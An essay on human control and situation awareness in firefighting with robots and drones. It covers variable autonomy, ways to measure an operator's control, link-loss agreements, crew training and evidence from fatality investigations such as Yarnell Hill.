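A relay officer decides what the commander hears. When a robot is in a building, somebody must also decide who controls it from moment to moment. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* distinguishes three positions for the operator. A person "in the loop" approves everything the robot does, as in remote driving. A person "on the loop" supervises and can step in, and a person "off the loop" has no part in controlling it. Variable autonomy lets the team switch between these arrangements during the work.

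Verhagen later tested the paper's version in the simulated office fire. The robot passes morally sensitive decisions to the operator and makes the rest itself, but the operator can take back any of them. The weakness is that if the software classifies a sensitive decision as routine, the robot keeps it unless the operator notices.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman held a 90-minute online focus group on how to measure whether the operator is really in control. The participants were five researchers, two from computer science and one each from engineering, law and human factors. All had published on meaningful human control, the principle that people should remain in control of autonomous machines and morally responsible for what the machines do. None took part as a firefighter, so the discussion provides ideas about measurement but little evidence of what works at a fire.

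One idea was to count the operator's interventions. Suppose the robot handles 20 decisions itself, five of which should have gone to the operator. The operator takes over four of those five and six of the other 15. His hit rate is 4/5, or 80%. His true discovery rate, the share of his interventions that were necessary, is 4/10, or 40%.

The evaluation method at the end of the paper sensibly uses both the hit rate and the true discovery rate. Two of the experts thought that only the hit rate matters, because an operator who intervenes unnecessarily still keeps the responsibility. That seems only partly right, because an operator who takes back all 20 decisions gets a perfect hit rate without needing any awareness, and loses the relief from workload that variable autonomy was meant to provide.

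That method adapts an existing procedure called the cascade approach, which scores four aspects of control on a six-point scale:

| Aspect | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| How much control the person and the robot exert | The design of the system, and how much control the operator felt |
| How involved the operator is | SAGAT questions about the situation |
| Whether the operator can understand the robot and intervene | SAGAT questions about the robot, plus the hit and true discovery rates |
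| Whether the operator understands their moral responsibility | An interview, plus how often the outcomes follow firefighting guidelines |

From the second aspect on, the running score can't be higher than the one before it, so one low score caps all the later ones. In the paper's example, an overloaded operator gets 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one gets 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator looks worse, but may understand the robot well and lack only the time to intervene, which the designers could fix by having the robot send fewer messages. The inexperienced operator needs training. The experts therefore wanted to see every individual score, and none wanted a pass mark.

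They also agreed that a robot is not under meaningful control when its operator misses a decision because of overload, even if the operator has the authority to overrule it. One described this as "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility". A single good or bad outcome proves little, so the method requires repeated simulations and an interview about each missed decision.

When Verhagen applied the method in the office fire experiment, people preferred being more involved to having a more autonomous robot. This doesn't show that they would have time to be more involved in a real fire.

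Boonyard and colleagues warn that automated systems may detect a sudden rise in temperature but fail to make clear that a person should take control. For handovers, they recommend combining visual, audible and vibrating signals with a countdown. Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, add that the person needs enough warning to prepare, and any relevant background. The robot at the shop might say, "Control to you in ten seconds. North-east corner, facing the door, left track slipping." Both groups offer advice, but neither measured how long people took to regain an accurate picture of the situation.

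Indoors, there is little time to warn an operator before a robot hands over control. If the operator needs 20 seconds to work out where the robot is and it travels at half a metre per second, it has to announce the handover ten metres before the difficult spot, which may be longer than the storeroom. The robot can stop before handing over to give the operator time to look around, but the fire keeps burning while it waits. A countdown also can't warn the operator of sudden hazards such as a falling beam.

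### Agreements settled before the fire

People and robots can prepare for some handovers by agreeing what each will do. In *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, Leijnse (2021) designed such agreements for a firefighter, a team leader and an AI agent on a mobile device. A work agreement is an explicit commitment from one member to another, and it can oblige, permit or forbid an action. The agreements specify whom the agent should notify, what kind of notification it should use, and whether a task should pass from a person to a robot. In her scenario, the weather changes during an incident and puts the firefighter in danger.

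Leijnse's research involved 11 specialists in human-agent teaming and 13 professional firefighters. Participants rated the agreements and the patterns of cooperation, and she also simulated the exchanges in software. She concludes that agreements fitted to the user would probably improve team performance significantly on decisions that involve competing values. But the ratings reflect what people expect of a design, so her conclusion has yet to be tested in a trial where crews work with and without the agreements.

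A lost radio link is a good test of the idea because the robot can no longer send anyone questions. The following agreement for the robot at the shop is invented. It includes a "shield mode" that lights a blue lamp on the robot's casing. The operator switches this mode on before people go behind the robot's water shield.

| Time without contact | Robot | Operator | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Stops and keeps its water shield running | Sees the picture turn grey, with the time of the last image | |
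| 15 seconds | Stays where it is | Radios "Robot link lost, no view of the ceiling" | Repeats it back and treats the ceiling as unknown |
| 45 seconds | Drives back to where it last had contact, or stays put in shield mode | Expects this without any message | Orders the crew out unless somebody else can see the ceiling |
| Contact returns | Reports its position and waits | Checks the picture and tells it to continue | Hears that the view is back |

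During these 45 seconds and afterward, everybody can predict what the robot will do, although nobody can communicate with it. This level 3 awareness of the machine comes from the agreement, not from a display. The agreement also settles whether the robot holds its shield or retreats when the link fails. The lamp matters because the people behind the shield can't see the operator's screen.

The rule works only if the robot and the operator start counting at about the same time. If the picture fails but commands still get through, the robot receives no sign of a fault. Both ends should therefore exchange a short signal every second and treat missing replies as a lost link.

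Someone also has to choose the five-second wait before the link is declared lost. If the radio sends one signal a second and loses one in ten at random, a rule that declares the link lost after three missing signals in a row would give a false alarm about every 18 minutes (such a run starts with probability 0.9 × 0.1³ each second). Waiting two more seconds, for five missing signals, would reduce this to about one every 31 hours. In a real building, signals tend to fail in clumps, for instance when the robot passes behind a steel shelf, so a fire service would have to measure signal losses in its own training building.

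The same agreement can list when the robot must ask while the link is working. It might have to ask before opening a door, because that can feed air to the fire, and before leaving people who are sheltering behind it.

### What the machine knows about the crew

A rule about people sheltering behind the robot works only if the robot has information that they are there. Holder and colleagues call for bi-directional transparency, in which people and AI agents can all get the information they need about the team, understand it and project what follows. They note that much less research has looked at how information flows from people to machines than from machines to people, and that software is still worse than people at recognising when somebody needs information they haven't asked for.

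A crew's location can be hard to establish indoors, where satellite positioning works poorly. Storeys are only about three metres apart, so an error of two metres in height can record the crew on the wrong floor. The robot would then have no record of anyone above the burning storeroom and would not send a warning. Speech can introduce the same error. The floor above the shop is called the first floor in Britain and the second floor in the United States, so software trained on American radio traffic could place a British crew one storey too low.

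Workload is harder for a machine to track. Holder and colleagues mention body sensors as a way to make an agent aware of people's performance and limits. Boonyard and colleagues cite a proof of concept that used brain signals to trigger visual alerts for tired drone operators. A firefighter's heart rate rises with fear and mental strain, but also when he carries a hose upstairs. If the software classifies the climb as overload and holds back messages, he might miss a warning about the floor.

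The machine's guesses about people's intentions may be the riskiest. When the two firefighters turn round in the corridor, they may be leaving, fetching a tool or following a voice. If the robot wrongly classifies this as leaving, it will take its shield to the stairs while they are still searching. Designers could look for such gaps in a machine's information using a method by Holder and Wang, which Holder and colleagues summarise. For an AI "junior analyst" in cyber security, Holder and Wang listed the information the software would need at each of Endsley's three levels, what it would produce and how uncertain that output would be.

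During the fire, the easiest safeguard is for the machine to display its assumptions about people as well as about the fire. If it shows "Crew: leaving by front stairs?", the commander can correct it with a word. Each question takes attention, so the machine should ask only when a wrong guess would change how it protects someone. Otherwise it can use information from what crews already do. In a roll call, for example, people state their number and location aloud, and a drone officer could enter the answers without asking the crew for anything more.

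### Practising with the machine, and with its failures

Crews need to practise what they have agreed to do if a link is lost, before they have to do it in smoke. The Swiss exercises pointed to a need for repeated practice with drones, and Verhagen stresses training for the TEAMS interface. London's drone pilots take a week-long course, with extra training for tasks such as night flying. Commanders who act on a drone's pictures also need practice, because they have to know what the pictures don't show.

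Holder and colleagues criticise much of the training that comes with AI systems because sessions are as short as possible, the data are often perfect, and trainers show what the system does especially well. They recommend using real data from the place where people will use the system, and letting users see it fail before they depend on it. They also point out that people judge a machine harshly when it makes an error no human would, such as labelling a flagpole as a person. A crew that has seen the robot mistake a water heater for a victim during training may be less likely to dismiss all its later reports.

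At the shop, the instructor could freeze the robot's video in one drill, cut the link in another and let the software mislabel a room in a third, without saying beforehand which failure to expect. Training is meant to make people remember earlier drills, although those memories would spoil a repeated test of awareness.

Holder and colleagues base this advice on professional experience, and the Swiss findings come from interviews. None of these works measured a crew's awareness before and after joint practice, or tested whether rehearsing one failure helps people notice a different one. Verhagen's simulations gave first evidence that people who carry out actions jointly with a machine learn more accurately how far to trust it. This supports, though only indirectly, drills in which the crew and the robot work together over demonstrations that the crew only watches.

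## Do gaps in awareness lead to deaths and injuries?

Fire services pay for displays, drills and drone officers partly because they hope better-informed crews will get hurt less. The experiments could not test this, because they measured participants' answers, victims found or time taken, and participants faced no real danger. The evidence about deaths comes mainly from accident investigations, which start with a death and look for its causes.

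### What fatality investigators record

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, has investigated firefighter deaths since 1998. According to a summary of its *Fire Fighter Fatality Investigation and Prevention Program*, it investigates about 40% of all firefighter deaths, so even a full count of its reports would leave out most deaths.

*Considering human factors during firefighter fatality investigations* (Haas, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the factors that NIOSH investigators commonly name when a firefighter dies of an injury. The first is size-up and risk assessment, meaning how well a crew judges the fire on arrival and afterwards. The others include crews that get separated and commanders who lose track of their people. All three involve awareness, but the list gives no frequencies. There seems to be no published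 count of how many reports name situation awareness or size-up. Such a count would also be hard to interpret, because Haas and colleagues, who work at NIOSH, say that investigators have not consistently assessed human factors. If a report doesn't mention awareness, the crew may have been well informed, or the investigators may not have asked about it.

Statistics on broader categories, such as human factors, don't show how often poor awareness leads to deaths and injuries. Haas and colleagues cite an analysis that found human factors were a primary contributor to 80% of incidents among wildland firefighters, but those factors included appetite for risk and safety culture. Another analysis, of 189 NIOSH reports, suggested that a high tolerance of risk in firefighting culture was one root cause. Risk tolerance is a different problem from poor awareness, because a crew can know that a floor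 is weak and go in anyway.

Brush and Kastros say in *The NIOSH 5*, a trade press article, that five factors, including improper risk assessment and inadequate communications, are present in nearly all the deaths NIOSH investigates. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how dangerous the factors are, because investigations of deaths don't show how often the factors occur at fires where nobody dies. For example, if poor communication occurs at 95% of fatal fires and 90% of nonfatal ones, a fire with poor communication is about twice as likely to be fatal as one without. If it occurs at only 30% of nonfatal fires, a fire with poor communication is about 44 times as likely to be fatal.

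### Yarnell Hill, 30 June 2013

The Yarnell Hill wildfire in Arizona killed 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots, an elite crew that fights wildfires on foot. The crew had spent the day beside "the black", ground that had already burned and was therefore fairly safe. That morning a supervisor had pointed out a cleared property, Boulder Springs Ranch, as a "bomb-proof" refuge. The table is based on the *Yarnell Hill Fire Serious Accident Investigation Report* (2013), by a state-appointed team. Most of the times are approximate.

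| Time | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 15:26 | The National Weather Service warns of thunderstorm winds of 40 to 50 miles per hour from the north-north-east | The fire's managers, and the crew by about 15:50 |
| 15:50 | A first, weaker wind shift turns the fire south-east, towards the town of Yarnell | The crew and most others |
| After 16:04 | The crew leaves the burned ground for the ranch | The crew; others heard that it was moving but misunderstood where |
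| 16:18 | The storm's gust front reaches the north end of the fire | Aviation radar; probably not the crew |
| 16:20 | The crew leaves the ridge road, goes down into a canyon and loses sight of the fire | The crew |
| 16:30 | The gust front reaches the south end and drives the fire south | Firefighters near the town; the ridge hid the fire from the crew |
| 16:39 | The crew radios that it is in front of the flames | The crew; listeners were confused |
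| 16:42 | The fire overruns the crew | |

The crew didn't know where the gust front was, and almost nobody else knew where the crew was.

The crew had received the forecast, so any failure was probably one of comprehension. An earlier warning, at 14:02, had forecast winds of up to 45 miles per hour that had not arrived. The investigators think the crew may have mistaken the 15:50 wind shift for the storm winds in the second warning, or discounted that warning, which was by then almost an hour old.

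Radar data could have distinguished the two winds. The gust front covered 13.5 miles in the 50 minutes before it reached the fire, or about 16 miles per hour. At that speed, it was still about four miles north of the fire at 16:04. With a forecasting program, the crew could have known that the strong wind hadn't arrived and was due at their end of the fire at about 16:30. This would have needed no new sensor, only a link between the radar and the crew. However, the report doesn't establish that anybody at the fire could see the radar data live. Predicting the fire would have been harder. The investigators note that even afterwards, with the best software, fire analysts can only approximate how a fire behaved in such a blow-up.

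The message also had to arrive by about 16:20, while the crew could still stay on the road or turn back. The fire was moving at 10 to 12 miles per hour when it caught them 600 yards from the ranch, a distance it could cover in about two minutes. At one mile per hour through the boulders and brush, the crew would have needed another 20 minutes. They had less than two minutes to prepare a place for their fire shelters, the reflective tents that firefighters carry as a last resort. A drone that detected the fire's turn at 16:30 would probably have been too late to get them to the ranch, but it might have given them several more minutes to find and clear a better place for the shelters.

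A tracker would have helped with the other missing fact, the crew's location. The leader of a neighbouring crew asked by radio whether Granite Mountain was in the black (ground that had already burned), and heard that they were picking their way through it towards a ranch. He asked which road they meant, and Granite Mountain's leader confirmed it. Both men thought they understood each other, but they had different ranches in mind. Read-backs can fail in this way because two people can repeat the same words and mean different places. A map showing the crew moving south-east would have been much harder to misread.

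Even if a map had shown the Granite Mountain crew's position, somebody would still have had to look at it while Yarnell was evacuating. An aircraft supervising the tanker drops was overhead, but the people aboard were busy with two jobs at once. At about 16:00 they asked whether to pause operations for a crew in a safety zone, and the operations chief replied that Granite Mountain was safe. Software could have sounded an alert when the crew left the burned ground, if it had a current map of that ground.

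After 16:39, a tanker full of fire retardant circled while the supervising aircraft called the crew seven times in four minutes to ask where they were. A tracker could have shown their location at once. It is much less certain that a drop could have reached them through the smoke or made a difference to a fire hotter than 2,000°F (about 1,100°C). The investigators recommended a review of technology such as GPS units and weather applications, but did not claim that it would have prevented the deaths.

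Wildland Fire Associates' *Granite Mountain IHC Entrapment and Burnover Investigation* (2013), written for the state's workplace safety regulator, found that the fire's managers never gave the crew a map or aerial photograph. The ranch looks close from the ridge, and a map would have helped the crew judge the real distance and compare the canyon with the longer road. Some management teams also require supervisors to call in by a set time to confirm that the LCES precautions are in place, but the managers at Yarnell had no such rule.

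### Gatlinburg and Tübingen

The fire that reached Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in November 2016 developed over days, which left more time to use forecasts. According to the National Park Service's *Chimney Tops 2 Fire*, it was burning on steep, rocky ground inside Great Smoky Mountains National Park when it was reported on 23 November. Crews spent the next three days preparing to contain it lower down. On 27 November the humidity dropped and the fire became more active. The next day it left the park and merged with other fires. The National Park Service puts the death toll at 14.

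The managers had some warning of wind. Wildfire Today found a forecast made specifically for the fire on the morning of 27 November, but none from 28 November. It also quotes a prediction that winds would build through the day to 20 miles per hour, with gusts of 40 by 6 p.m. The strongest gust it lists for Gatlinburg's county on 28 November was 60 miles per hour. According to Wildfire Today, the park's review concluded that the managers did not see the potential for a rare, high-risk event. The weather service had issued no Red Flag Warning, its alert for dangerous fire weather. The park's fire management officer had not brought in the duty officers that the fire plan required, according to National Parks Traveler, which left fewer people to notice a change.

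A computer model might have helped more here than at Yarnell, because there were hours to run it. KSL's *Inadequate warning by park officials in Smokies fire* reports that a separate review of the city's and county's response raised the idea of using weather service wind data to model the fire's progress. But fires from fallen power lines also contributed to the disaster, and a model of the park fire alone would have missed them. Warnings also had to pass between organisations, and the park's review recommended better radio links with responders outside the federal system.

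National Parks Traveler reports that Gatlinburg had several fires with several starting points, which made it impossible to prove which fire had killed a particular person. So even with all the facts, nobody can show that better situation awareness in the park office would have saved that person.

A 2005 building fire in Tübingen, Germany, more closely resembles the search at the shop. According to *Development and validation of a questionnaire, the REST-Q Fire*, a team went into the attic without telling anyone outside. Their air ran out and they called a mayday, but the support team reached them too late, and two firefighters died.

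Only the people in the attic knew the team's location. A tracker might have supplied it, but indoor tracking tends to confuse an attic with the floor below. A transmitter on the breathing apparatus that reported the remaining air could have been more useful, because it might have prompted someone to call the team out before the mayday. It would not have shown where they were, though. The support team also arrived late for more than one reason, so the missing location may have contributed to the accident without fully explaining it.

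NIOSH continues to investigate similar events. NVFC's *NIOSH Releases Investigation Reports on Two Firefighter Incidents* (2026) announced one report about three firefighters burned while searching a Texas apartment building and another about a near miss involving breathing apparatus.

### When the machine is the hazard

A drone lookout at Yarnell would have had to share airspace with tankers and helicopters, at the risk of a collision. On 9 January 2025, a small private drone and a Canadair "Super Scooper" water bomber collided over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) reports that the drone took off from the top of a car park, and that its pilot could no longer see it after steering it over 1.5 miles towards the fires.

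A drone that hit a Super Scooper plane over the Palisades wildfire made a six-inch hole in the front edge of the plane's left wing. The damage grounded the plane for five days, according to Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire* (2025). The Justice Department described the drone as an imminent safety hazard to the crew. The drone's pilot pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, according to ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025).

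The drone belonged to someone outside the firefighting team, who was flying it in restricted airspace and was not in communication with the crews. The collision is evidence that an operator who can't see his drone can endanger a flight crew, and that the damage can ground a plane when crews need it. It isn't evidence that firefighters lose awareness when they work with machines. That would require cases in which a fire service's own robot or software misled its crew, and this collision can't show how often that happens.

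An authorised drone would have a pilot in touch with the other aircraft, which should make a collision less likely. But a fire service that adds drones to improve awareness also adds objects for its aircraft to avoid, and it should take that added risk into account.

### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain a death?

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, objects that researchers count losses of situation awareness and treat them as causes of accidents, as if they had observed these losses. Practitioners then face accusations in investigations, court cases and inquests that they lost situation awareness.

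Explaining deaths by a loss of awareness can be circular. If the only evidence that a crew was unaware of the danger is that the danger killed them, then saying they died because they lost awareness explains nothing. Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator who knows that the wind turned at 16:30 will see the 15:26 warning as the one message that mattered, although it was one of many that day. The state's investigation team at Yarnell tried to avoid this by listing what the crew probably knew at each decision. It stated that nobody can "lose" situational awareness unless they fall asleep or are knocked unconscious, and that the useful question is what people were paying attention to and why.

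That goes too far, since a person who is wide awake can hold a false picture of a fire. But the Yarnell evidence supports two claims, one much more strongly than the other. Radio traffic and the search, which started in the wrong place, clearly show that other people did not know the crew's position, without using the deaths as evidence. A helicopter took nearly an hour to find the crew, about a mile from their last known location. The claim that the crew misread the weather is an inference. The investigators could verify no communication from the crew between 16:04 and 16:37, and they admit that they may have described a more deliberate thought process than the real one.

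Other people also had gaps in awareness that afternoon but survived, which weakens the inference further. The supervisor protecting Yarnell had expected the fire to take an hour to get from his first trigger point to the town. It covered about a mile in 15 minutes, and he later said that his trigger points had not been valid even "by one half". His firefighters had vehicles and a road, and they got out, the last of them reaching the highway at 16:40. The owners of Boulder Springs Ranch realised how close the fire was when one of them happened to go outside to check on her dog. They survived because their buildings resisted fire and they had cleared the ground around the buildings.

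Awareness alone did not decide who lived. Firefighters in Yarnell also had gaps in awareness, but mobility, distance and cleared ground gave some people a margin for error, while the Granite Mountain crew had almost no margin because they were on foot in heavy brush.

Investigators can also draw different lessons from the same deaths. The state's team treated the standard firefighting orders as principles that need judgement and found no violation of policy. Wildland Fire Associates treated the orders as rules and included a chapter on departures from standard practice. It also argued that the plan was weak, because a 20-person crew can clear only 436 feet of line an hour in that vegetation and the fire was spreading faster. If that is right, better information about the crew's chances might have kept them off the ridge.

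Defenders of the concept reply that researchers can measure awareness before anyone knows the outcome. A SAGAT score taken at minute three, for example, can't be a restatement of what happens at minute ten. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), which answers a different critique of the field, cites Endsley's finding that awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies with objective measures. Bakdash and colleagues found a weaker link, but even that answers the charge that the concept is empty.

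The reply works for experiments, but Dekker's complaint about investigations largely stands. Investigators of the Yarnell fire could not pause it, as experimenters pause a simulation, to ask the crew where the gust front was. An investigator can fairly say that a specific person lacked a specific fact and use the radio log to show why. Without those details, a fire service can't learn what to change from a finding that "loss of awareness" was the cause.

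### From a better score to fewer funerals

Awareness can correlate with performance without correlating with injuries. The RescueBot score counted rescues and speed but not injuries to the rescuers. A real crew that knows more might rescue more people by going further into the building, which could put its members in more danger. The state's team thought something like this happened at Yarnell. The crew were safe on the burned ground but could do no good there, so they probably moved to help defend the town. A simulator that scored only houses saved might have given them a higher score for moving.

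Deaths are also too rare to show a modest improvement. *Development and validation of a questionnaire, the REST-Q Fire* cites 18 US firefighter deaths in firefighting operations in 2019. If trackers prevented a third of such deaths, the number would fall to 12 a year. But a count of 18 varies by about four from year to year through chance alone, so a fall of six in one year would be weak evidence that the trackers worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about seven years of national data before the trackers and seven years after, with nothing else changing. If trackers prevented a tenth of the deaths, they would need about 80 years on each side. Deaths also come in clusters, such as the Yarnell fire, which alone killed more firefighters than the 2019 total, and this makes a change harder to detect.

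Injuries are far more common than deaths. Haas and colleagues cite 65,650 line-of-duty injuries among US firefighters in 2022. But that total includes slips, trips and strains that a thermal camera would not prevent, so a real reduction in the injuries that depend on awareness might not show up in it.

Near misses would give researchers more events to study than deaths and injuries, but many probably go unreported. A crew that leaves a room two minutes before the ceiling falls may never know how close it came. Robots complicate the count because they record video, so a fire service that buys one might log more near misses the next year even if no more occurred.

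Robots can also prevent injuries by entering buildings in place of people, even if nobody becomes better informed. Suppose a fire service sends people into burning buildings 1,000 times a year, and each entry carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious injury. It would expect one serious injury a year. If robots replaced people in 400 of those entries, it would expect 0.6, or 0.75 if the remaining crews became less aware and their risk per entry rose by a quarter. Expected injuries would fall even though awareness got worse, and someone comparing injuries before and after could wrongly conclude that the robots had kept crews informed.

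To separate the two effects, researchers need to know both how often people were exposed to danger and how often they were hurt. In *Line-of-Duty Deaths Among Firefighters in Poland*, Pająk, Gruchała and colleagues (2026) aimed to estimate death rates relative to exposure, using deaths from 1995 to 2025. Robots would make even those rates hard to compare over time. If robots take over the entries where nobody is trapped, firefighters will be left with the urgent ones, such as the search for the tenant above the shop. The risk per entry could then rise even if every crew knew as much about the fire as before.
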